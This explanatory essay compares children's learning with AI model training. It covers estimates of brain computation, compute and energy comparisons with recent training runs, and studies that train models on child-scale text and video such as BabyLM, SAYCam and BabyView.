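All four versions would then take the same tests, using only text and ordinary photographs. The tests should include physical puzzles, such as what happens when someone pours hot water onto ice, and subjects unrelated to the sensors, such as mathematics. The second version should also train without its extra bands about half the time, so that it is used to ordinary photographs.

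Each version would need several training runs, because scores vary by chance. In Lehmann and colleagues' mapping tests, scores from repeated runs typically had a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If reasoning scores vary as much, detecting a half-point difference with 80% probability would take about ten runs of each version. Those runs would be affordable for small models but very expensive for large ones, and a benefit might appear only in large models.

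If the second version beat the other three on the physical puzzles but not in mathematics, it would have learned something about the physical world from the invisible bands. If it also beat them in mathematics, that would be the first real evidence that the invisible bands improve reasoning in general.

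## Computation in a childhood and in a training run

Learning takes computation as well as data. Llama 3.1's training text contains about 140,000 times as many words as an average twelve-year-old has heard, but by a widely used central estimate, its training took only about 100 times as much computation as the child's brain has done. That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, because neuroscientists don't know which of the brain's biological details matter for thinking.

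### Counting signals at synapses

The central estimate comes from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do every mental task a brain can do, given the right software, rather than how many operations the brain itself performs. In Carlsmith's analogy, an engineer looking at a steel bridge can work out how many bricks would be enough to build another bridge across the same river, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge equals.

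The method Carlsmith trusts most counts signals between cells. When a neuron fires, a spike travels along its fibre to synapses with other neurons, where it can release chemicals that make those neurons more or less likely to fire. The cost of imitating this is

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. The firing rate is harder to measure, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith therefore relies mainly on evidence about energy use. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons in the cortex averaged 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Lennie's own estimate was 0.16 spikes per second. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, whereas many older estimates assumed about 100.

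In the simplest model, each spike counts as 1 FLOP because it adds a fixed amount (the strength of the synapse) to the receiving neuron's voltage. In a real neuron, the effect builds up and fades over time, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar counted 40 FLOP per spike to capture this. Carlsmith allows up to 100. Multiplying the number of synapses by the spikes per second at each synapse and the FLOP per spike gives 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1, or 10¹³ FLOP/s, for the lowest values and 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, for the highest.

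A simulation must also compute when each neuron fires. A simple model takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks charged particles flowing through the cell's membrane, takes about a million. For 10¹¹ neurons, the detailed model alone needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of the range. Carlsmith guesses that learning and other kinds of signal, such as chemicals that spread between cells, don't push the total above the range, mostly because they are slower or less precise than spikes.

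Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for a computer with the right software to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and less than 10% likely that it would need more than 10²¹. One Nvidia H100, the chip Meta used to train Llama 3.1, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

### Checks from the retina, energy and communication

Carlsmith compared the synapse count with several other estimates, most of which are even less certain.

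| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Signals at synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Retina, if it only detects edges and motion | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Retina, from neural networks that predict its output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Visual cortex, from image recognition | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Energy limit, if each FLOP erases one bit | at most 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication, compared with one graphics chip | 10¹⁴ or less |
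| Communication, compared with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

One way to estimate the brain's computation is to scale up from the retina, because researchers know its inputs, its outputs and roughly what it does. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with 10⁹ calculations per second, assuming that it only detects edges and motion. But a retina also adapts to changes in brightness and anticipates where a moving object will be. Neural networks that predict the spikes of ganglion cells capture more of this, and would need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina. The brain is between 1,000 and 1 million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, energy use, neurons or synapses. Scaling up both retina estimates therefore gives a range of 10¹² to 10²⁰ calculations per second for the brain, which is too wide to rule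 out much.

Image recognition gives a middle estimate. One network needs about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a photograph, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to keep up with a person who recognises ten images a second. If matching human accuracy would take 100 times as much, and a person uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity for this task, the whole brain comes to 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls the assumed values "very made-up".

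The energy limit comes from Landauer's principle in physics, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts could erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Today's digital circuits erase many bits per multiplication, and a brain that erased as many would be limited to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. But a computer can in theory do almost any calculation while erasing very few bits, so this limit isn't firm.

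Communication-based estimates of the brain's computation depend on how fast information moves within the brain. Paul Christiano, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, judged that the brain moves information no better than a single V100 graphics chip, which performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts compared communication within the brain to communication within eight supercomputers and got a FLOP/s estimate at least 100 times higher. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

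### Computation inside a single neuron

The range could be too low, mainly because a neuron may do much more than add up its inputs. Most of its synapses are on dendrites, branches that can produce their own spikes and combine nearby signals in complicated ways.

In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed simulation of one large neuron in the cortex. In the 2020 version that Carlsmith discusses, accurate prediction required a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. When they removed the effect of one type of receptor, called NMDA, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

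The seven-layer network does about 10 million multiplications and as many additions per simulated millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If simulating each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons took a network like this, the total would be 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times the central estimate.

That total is probably far too high. Beniaguev and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller network might work as well. The calculation also treats every neuron as a large cortical cell, but Frederico Azevedo and colleagues (2009) found that only about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cortex. Most of the others are very small cerebellar neurons with few inputs. Counting only cortical neurons lowers the total to about 3 × 10²⁰.

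The argument for the higher figure also has a gap, because predicting what a system will do can take much more computation than the system usefully performs. Carlsmith gives the example of supercomputers that forecast hurricanes. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested a direct test: teaching a living neuron a task that their network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron succeeded, that would be strong evidence for the higher figure.

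Dario Amodei, another adviser to Open Philanthropy at the time and now the head of Anthropic, suggested a reason to expect a smaller increase. Dendrites branch like a tree, so each one combines only its own inputs. If each addition takes 1 FLOP and turning a sum into an output takes 10, a neuron with 1,000 inputs and no active dendrites needs 1,010 FLOP. Splitting the inputs among ten dendrites, each with its own output, raises this to only 1,120.

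This argument assumes that the simulation updates every input at every step. Updating 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses 1,000 times a second takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at 1 FLOP per update. Carlsmith's estimate is lower because it counts computation only when a spike arrives. If the dendrites still needed updating every millisecond, that could multiply the total by 100 or more.

Experiments have not settled how much detail a brain simulation needs. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote his report, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

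### Whether one gaming computer could be enough

Steven Byrnes argues for a much lower figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run, at human speed, an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. The card performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. He assumes researchers already know how to build such an AI and have had about three years to make it efficient.

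Byrnes uses Carlsmith's method but prefers 10¹⁴ synapses and 1 FLOP per spike, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Byrnes considers even this higher than necessary, because programmers who understood how the brain learns could program that method directly instead of simulating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it would need vastly more steps to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication.

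Byrnes later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. Imperfect emulators worked well on 25-megahertz PCs, but a programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful one struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz machine. Byrnes guesses that skipping the biological detail would reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 100, but doesn't justify that number.

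A reader of Byrnes's post objected that graphics cards reach their top speed only when they multiply large blocks of mostly nonzero numbers. Most of the brain's synapses are inactive at any moment, so a card simulating them would spend most of its time multiplying by zero. The reader estimated that running a brain model this way would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and that moving the data in and out of memory would require about 100 cards. Byrnes replied that a program wouldn't need to represent every synapse separately. That could be true, but nobody has yet found a way to write such a program.

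Memory could also be a problem. Byrnes originally estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, then raised this limit to 100 after readers pointed to Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of its own memory, so it could not hold the knowledge of a brain that stores close to 100. Byrnes kept the original odds after raising the estimate.

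Like Carlsmith, I find the case for an estimate below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s more convincing than the case for one far above it. But Byrnes's factor of 100 is the saving that better software might bring, not a measure of how much computation a child's neurons do.

### Eighteen years of computation

Eighteen years is about 570 million seconds, including nights, because neurons keep firing during sleep. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a childhood comes to about 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

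For a model, the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives the total. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The table compares a childhood with this run and with the training of xAI's Grok 4 (2025), which took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Estimate for the brain | FLOP/s | FLOP in 18 years | Llama 3.1 ÷ childhood | Grok 4 ÷ childhood |
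|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | 6 × 10²¹ | 6,700 | 88,000 |
| Byrnes, upper limit | 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10²² | 670 | 8,800 |
| Carlsmith, central | 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²³ | 67 | 880 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 | 9 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues, scaled up | 2 × 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 0.00003 | 0.0004 |

Llama 3.1's training used less computation than one childhood at the high end of Carlsmith's range, and as much as thousands of childhoods at the low end.

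These ratios depend heavily on the number of FLOP chosen to represent a spike. A FLOP in a training run is an exact calculation, usually on 16-bit numbers. A synapse is noisy, often releases nothing when a spike arrives, and has a strength with only about 5 bits of precision, but it also stores information and can change with use. Counting each spike as 100 FLOP instead of 1 multiplies the childhood total by 100.

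The child and the model differ more in computation per word than in total computation. By age twelve, a child's brain has done nearly 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for every word the child has heard, at the central estimate. Llama 3.1's training took about 3 × 10¹² FLOP per word, roughly 1,400 times less. Much of the brain's computation is unrelated to language, but even if only a tenth were related, the child would still have done about 140 times as much computation per word as Llama 3.1.

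### Forecasts based on the brain

Carlsmith's report was part of a larger attempt to predict the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, used its figures in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which estimated how much training compute such a system would need and when somebody would be able to afford it.

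Two of Cotra's anchors, or reference points, mark the ends of the range. Under the lifetime anchor, training takes about as much computation as a person does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds (about 32 years), that is 10²⁴ FLOP. The evolution anchor is the total computation in the nervous systems of all animals since neurons first appeared. If all the animals alive at any time together perform about 10²⁵ FLOP/s, the total over 10¹⁶ seconds is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

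Google's PaLM passed the lifetime figure in 2022, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but did not transform the world. Cotra had given the lifetime anchor little weight and assumed that AI would need more computation than a brain to learn the same things. The evolution figure is still 200 trillion times larger than Grok 4's training compute. Cotra put most of the forecast's weight on anchors between these two, which combined the brain's FLOP/s with guesses about how much data a network of that size would need.

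The 2020 report gave a median date of around 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040, partly because AI that could automate AI research might be enough to start the transformation. Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years also looks too cautious now. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for language models had halved about every eight months. When it falls that quickly, an anchor fixed by biology soon stops being a useful guide to dates.

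### The largest training runs

Epoch AI's summary of its data, as of September 2026, lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known. It reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. At that rate, compute doubles roughly every five months.

The figure for any one model is much less certain. When a developer doesn't disclose parameters and tokens, outsiders can estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If each chip ran at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about a third of its peak, the total was roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For models with even less public information, Epoch AI compares their test scores with those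 of models whose compute it can estimate. Epoch AI's most confident estimates have a margin of error of a factor of 3, which for Grok 4 would mean a range of 1.7 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

If the record for training computation had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026. No run that large is publicly known. Secrecy may explain part of this, but such runs also tie up many chips. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 graphics chips, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000 and needed many of them to serve users and run experiments.

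Developers have also found other uses for their compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains that OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training, where it could improve a smaller model faster. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP suggests something similar. The company later clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

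Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on that post, thinks Anthropic's largest models may have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He guesses about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the model whose training Anthropic has delayed until January 2027. That would equal the computation in about 2,600 childhoods, using the central estimate for the brain.

The hardware for such runs is being built. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. That is about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a month if GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵. But about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 has come from longer runs, and Epoch AI expects these to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. After that, developers would have to add chips faster to keep training compute growing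 at the same rate.

### Energy

A brain uses about 20 watts, so 18 years of brain activity takes about 3.2 megawatt-hours. Training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million chip-hours at up to 700 watts per chip, according to Meta's documentation. That is up to 21.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or about 6,800 times as much as the brain uses in 18 years. The leaked figures for GPT-4 imply a similar amount, 22 to 24 GWh at 400 watts per chip. At Llama 3.1's efficiency, training Grok 4 would have taken nearly 300 GWh.

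These figures leave out the energy used by cooling and other equipment, which would add to the model's total. They also leave out the rest of the child's body, which the brain depends on and which uses several times as much energy as the brain.

The common conclusion that the brain computes far more efficiently than a chip depends on an uncertain estimate of how much the brain computes. Llama 3.1's training took about one joule for every 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A brain that did the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts would get 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule, a hundred times as many. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, the brain and the chip would be equally efficient, and at the high end the brain would be 10,000 times more efficient. We know with more confidence that a child learns to talk, walk and reason on a few megawatt-hours, however many operations that takes.

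### One training run and many users

A childhood educates one person, while a developer can make as many copies of a trained model as it wants. If the energy used to train Llama 3.1 is divided among a million users, each user's share is about 22 kilowatt-hours, which a brain uses in 45 days. Each user's share of the compute is 3.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 10 hours of brain activity at the central estimate.

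Byrnes compares the computation needed for training with the computation needed for use. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's work. For Llama 3.1, generating ten tokens a second continuously for a year would take 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/150,000 of its training compute. Training a model for a single user would therefore be extremely wasteful, but developers train models for many users. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that, by an upper estimate, nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models.

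Developers can copy a trained model without further training, whereas every new engineer has to grow up. At the central estimate, the brains of a million engineers do about as much computation by age 18 as 15,000 training runs of Llama 3.1. Running the copies still takes compute, and Transformer cites an estimate that OpenAI uses 44% of its compute to serve users. The figures for training compute also cover only the final run and exclude experiments and failed attempts, just as the figure for a childhood excludes the evolution that shaped the child's brain.

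## Models trained on a child's amount of data

Large language models are trained on far more words than a child hears, but that doesn't show how many they need. Researchers have tested this by training models on about as many words as a child hears, or on video from cameras that children wore. These models learn a good deal of grammar and the names of many common objects, but very little about how the world works.

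### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM, an annual contest that began in 2023, limits training text to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) notes that children can learn language from fewer than 100 million words. At Frank's average rate, a child hears 10 million words in about 18 months and 100 million in about 15 years.

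In the 2024 round, models that read the same text more times generally scored better, which favoured teams with more computers. Since 2025 the organisers have therefore limited the total number of words a model can read, counting repeats, to a billion in the larger track and 100 million in the smaller one. This allows ten passes through a full-sized collection. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) add in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that children don't hear everything hundreds of times.

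Only part of the text resembles what a child hears. The organisers' 100-million-word collection includes 28 million words from conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories, 22 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified version of Wikipedia. Most of the rest is adult conversation. Entrants can also use their own text.

Most of the tests compare the probabilities a model gives to different pieces of text, so the model doesn't have to follow instructions. In BLiMP, the main grammar test, a model passes an item if it gives "the keys are on the table" a higher probability than "the keys is on the table". Other tests cover simple facts about the world or keeping track of objects that someone moves between boxes. A separate group measures how closely models resemble people, for example whether the words a model gives a low probability are the ones that slow human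 readers down.

### Methods that worked

GPT-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won the 2024 BabyLM Challenge by combining two kinds of training. Most language models learn to predict each word from the words before it. An older family, which began with Google's BERT, learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. GPT-BERT does both with the same weights. It predicts each hidden word from the position just before it, as an ordinary model does for the next word, which makes the two tasks compatible.

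The organisers used GPT-BERT as a baseline in 2025. The table compares it with that year's winners and with GPT-2, an ordinary next-word model that OpenAI designed in 2019. The scores come from *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Word limit | Language tasks | Resemblance to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, equal mix of both tasks | 100 million | 62.7 | 24.2 |
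| Simple Diffusion, winner on language tasks | 100 million | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| CLASS-IT, winner on resemblance | 100 million | 52.9 | 20.4 |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| GPT-BERT, equal mix of both tasks | 10 million | 57.3 | 13.4 |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay, winner on language tasks | 10 million | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| MoEP, winner on resemblance | 10 million | 53.2 | 31.5 |
| GPT-2 | 10 million | 49.1 | 19.8 |

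None of the winners in the larger track beat GPT-BERT. In the smaller track, AMLM-Hard-Decay scored a point higher than GPT-BERT on the language tasks by hiding the words that were hardest for the model to predict.

GPT-BERT trained on 10 million words scored higher on the language tasks than GPT-2 trained on 100 million, so the choice of method mattered more than a tenfold increase in data. GPT-BERT's mixture of training tasks may not explain the whole difference, because its network also differs from GPT-2's in several ways.

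In the 2026 round, the leading entries in the smaller track had very similar scores. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, recorded the public leaderboard on 8 September. Their model led with an average of 42.25 across nine tests, and the best entries from other teams scored between 40.67 and 41.80. An AI research system called Qiushi Engine reviewed the literature, devised the methods and ran the experiments. One of its methods was to restate passages more briefly and use the saved words for other material.

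Rewriting also helped in a new track for models of English, Dutch and Chinese. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) used a large language model to summarise the English text and translate it into the other two languages. They also used a bigger network that reads single characters instead of larger tokens. Together, these changes raised the score 11 points above their baseline, and the model ranked first when they submitted it.

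The word limit doesn't include the text used to train the rewriting model, which is far more than any child hears. That model determined what to keep and how to phrase it. Results from rewritten text therefore show how much a small model can learn from well-chosen text, but not that it could learn as much from the original 100 million words.

### Ordering the text and adding pictures

The most common approach among entrants in 2025 was to present text in order of difficulty, but the best results came from changes to the network or the training task. Ordering can help with particular skills. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that ordering slightly lowered one model's accuracy on BLiMP but raised its score by 8.5 points on a supplementary test that includes questions and answers.

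Ordering training data by difficulty may help less than the comparison with school suggests. Frank cites research showing that parents don't typically adjust their language closely to a child's level, so children may not get carefully ordered input either.

The organisers also provided captioned images, but no entry in the image track beat their baseline models in 2024 or 2025. The track had only one entry in 2025, which scored 26.7 on the visual tests, against 49.7 for the better baseline. According to a paper in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop*, models trained on images and text also tend to do worse on language-only tests.

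This is weak evidence about whether seeing helps a learner. Half the words in the image collection come with photographs, and the captions describe them much more directly than family conversation describes a room. Entrants also received the images already processed, which may limit performance, according to one of the 2025 workshop papers. The model in that paper still beat the baselines, using a network that adjusts how much the picture is used for each word.

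### Grammar without much knowledge

The 2026 results differ sharply between tests. For the 10-million-word limit, the table gives the range of scores among the ten models that Yang and colleagues list. For the larger limit, it gives the best score reported during the contest.

| Test | Word limit | Score | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 10 million | 67–73% | 50% |
| Grammar (BLiMP), multilingual track | 100 million | 81% | 50% |
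| Basic world knowledge (EWoK) | 100 million | 60% | 50% |
| Keeping track of moved objects | 10 million | 17–29% | about 20% |
| Everyday physical common sense | 10 million | 36–41% | 37.5% |

The 81% comes from *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), which also reports 86% on a similar French test for a model trained only on French. A model would score 81% if it knew the answer to about 62% of the pairs and guessed the rest. By the same calculation, a model that scored 60% on world knowledge would know a fifth of the answers.

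Some of the 2025 models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. This is good evidence for the organisers' conclusion in Wilcox (2025) that a human amount of text is enough to learn robust generalisations about language. They add that no model has yet learned these in a way that a person plausibly could.

Choosing the better of two sentences is also much easier than holding a conversation. Another 2025 workshop paper tested whether models can detect when a speaker breaks the usual expectations of conversation, such as being relevant and giving enough information. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

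These models also can't reliably learn a task from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to use instructions and examples in place of some tests that need extra training, but the models were not good enough. The researchers cite earlier work in which the circuits for this kind of learning appeared only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, many times what a child hears.

### Learning from conversations at home

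The BabyLM collection mixes so many sources that it can't show what a model would learn from one child's home. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained GPT-2 and GPT-BERT models on transcripts from 20 English-speaking families in BabyView, a collection of recordings from cameras that children wear. The family with the most data supplied about 726,000 tokens, and all 20 together supplied 2.8 million. To keep the tests fair, Feng and colleagues removed every test item containing a word that never occurs in the recordings.

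The models learned some grammar even from so little text. On Zorro, a grammar test with simple vocabulary, GPT-2 averaged 55% when trained on one family's data and reached 67% when trained on data from all the families. On world knowledge, it stayed at 50%, no better than guessing, regardless of how much of the data it was trained on.

Models improved steadily on both kinds of test as they were trained on more data, up to 200 million words, from TinyDialogues, a set of GPT-4-written conversations with children. Real families may leave too much unsaid for a model to learn well from their conversations. A parent who sees a cup near the edge of a table says "careful" without explaining that unsupported objects fall. GPT-4 had already learned about the world from a huge amount of text and could put more of that knowledge into words.

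Models trained on similar amounts of text from different families sometimes scored several points apart. Feng and colleagues examined 175 features of the transcripts to find out why, and found that the better models were trained on transcripts with more varied sentence structure and stronger links between neighbouring words. But they had only 25 datasets to compare, so some of these patterns could be due to chance.

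Feng and Frank later took samples of 100,000 words from each of 16 children and trained nine models per child. Differences in the models' grammar scores between children were small compared with those between repeated samples and training runs. Some of the variation in the earlier study may therefore have been noise.

The 16 homes differed in vocabulary. A model trained on speech from one home needed 0.77 fewer bits per word to predict new speech from that home than speech from the others. About 95% of this advantage came from the 6% of test words that were missing from the model's training sample. These could be the names of relatives, pets or unusual toys. The advantage was still 0.46 bits per word on recordings made six to twelve months later.

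Much of this needs no neural network. A program that counts sequences of up to five words produced almost the same pattern of similarity between homes. It also predicted new speech at least as well as GPT-2 until the training text reached 400,000 to 1.6 million words, depending on how carefully Feng and Frank tuned GPT-2.

Training a model on speech from more homes, while keeping the total at 100,000 words, made it better at predicting speech from the whole group. It did not clearly improve the model's grammar. A child who hears only one family may therefore miss many words but lose little of the evidence about how sentences work.

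### Matching words to what a child sees

Transcripts don show the objects that people are talking about. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), by Wai Keen Vong, Wentao Wang, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake, paired transcripts of speech with video frames from the same moments. The frames came from 61 hours of video, recorded by a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings belong to SAYCam, a collection from three children.

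Their model turns each frame into a list of numbers and each utterance into another list of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar when the frame and utterance occurred together, and dissimilar when they did not. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity between frame i and utterance j, the error for frame i is

−log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)]

where τ is a number that sets how strongly small differences count. The error is low when the frame is much more similar to its own utterance than to the others. A single frame of a kitchen doesn't reveal which object "spoon" refers to, but over many frames, spoons appear with the word more often than other objects do.

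To test the model, the researchers gave it a word and four images and checked which image it matched with the word. On frames from the same child's video, it chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 67%. On photographs of objects against a plain background, which looked unlike the child's home, the child-trained model averaged 35%.

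Later studies confirmed and slightly improved the result. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to get seven times as much training data and repeated the experiment with all three SAYCam children. The models again learned to match words with objects, though accuracy varied between children. *Objects Before Words* (2026) gained 2.6 points on frames from the original child's video by first picking out objects and tracking them across frames. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) showed that a model can also learn the words from a single pass through the video in its original order.

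More video alone doesn't solve the problem. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026), Frank, Tan and colleagues trained models on 2,441 hours of BabyView video from 48 children and tested them on 60 common objects. The best model chose the right photograph 81.6% of the time, but its image-processing part had already learned from 1.7 billion internet pictures. Models whose image-processing part had learned only from the children's video scored far lower at every amount of data.

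Both kinds of image network could sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly, but they performed differently when they had to learn names from cluttered, moving scenes. A learner that already sees well can apparently learn what words refer to from a child's amount of speech.

Most of the speech was also of little use for learning these names. A commercial AI model classified only 10% of utterances as referring to something visible in the frame, while people's ratings of a sample gave an estimate of about 16%. Training only on the utterances the AI model selected raised the score from 81.6% to 88.8%. A child may filter speech in a similar way by following a parent's gaze or pointing finger.

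### Learning to see from a child's video

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2024), Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks on about 200 hours of video from one SAYCam child, without words or labels. On average, the best networks reached 70% of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by category. Networks that filled in missing parts of a picture got rough outlines and colours right but struggled with finer details. Results were very similar for networks trained on video from the other two children.

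A newer model closes much more of the gap, at least for motion and physical objects. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained BabyZWM on 868 hours of BabyView video, about three months of a child's waking life. The model receives one full frame and 10% of another from less than half a second later, and has to fill in the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the model can use the few pieces of the second to work out what moved.

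The researchers can extract information from the trained model by changing its input. To find the outline of a cup, for example, they shift one small patch of the cup and have the model predict the rest of the picture. Whatever moves with the patch in the prediction is part of the cup. This method requires no labelled examples.

BabyZWM was about as good at tracking motion in real videos as systems trained on labelled data. It identified which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy, better than GPT-4o. However, it had two views of each scene, while some of the models it was compared with estimate depth from one. It was close to perfect at predicting short events, such as what happens to an object when a hand pulls away the object beneath it. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did almost as well on most tasks.

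In its original form, Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 also came close to 100% on most of the physical events, but it didn't when Aw and colleagues trained it on BabyView. So the children's video contained enough information to do well on these tests, and one training method extracted much more of it than another. The tests don't cover everything an infant learns about objects. For example, none of the events lasts long enough to show whether the model still represents a toy after it is hidden.

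### Children's word learning speeds up

Children and models also differ in how their learning changes over time. Frank and colleagues converted the models' training data into years of experience, counting 4,000 waking hours as a year. One-year-olds recognise few of the test words, even though they have had more hours of experience than the models. They then learn very fast in their second year, while the models improve more gradually.

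Frank's *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) examined this difference in 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. Each child's parents had filled in a checklist at least three times to record which words the child said.

The analysis treats learning a word as the gradual build-up of evidence. In Frank's model,

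odds that a child says a word = child's efficiency × (age / 18 months)^κ ÷ difficulty of the word

Age stands in for the amount of speech a child has heard, since children hear about as many words a month at age two as at age one. The exponent κ (kappa) measures how steeply the odds rise with experience. If κ is 1, each hour of speech adds equally to the odds, so doubling the experience doubles the odds. If κ is above 1, later hours add more than earlier ones.

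If a child has a 50% chance of saying a word at 20 months, that chance rises to 52% by 22 months when κ is 1 and to 74% when κ is 11.

Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across five groups of children. The results changed little when Frank used only some of the words or a stricter filter for suspicious records. A version with κ fixed at 1 fitted very badly. Its estimates of the ages at which children learn the words ranged from 5 months to 21 years, although many of the children had said these words before they turned three.

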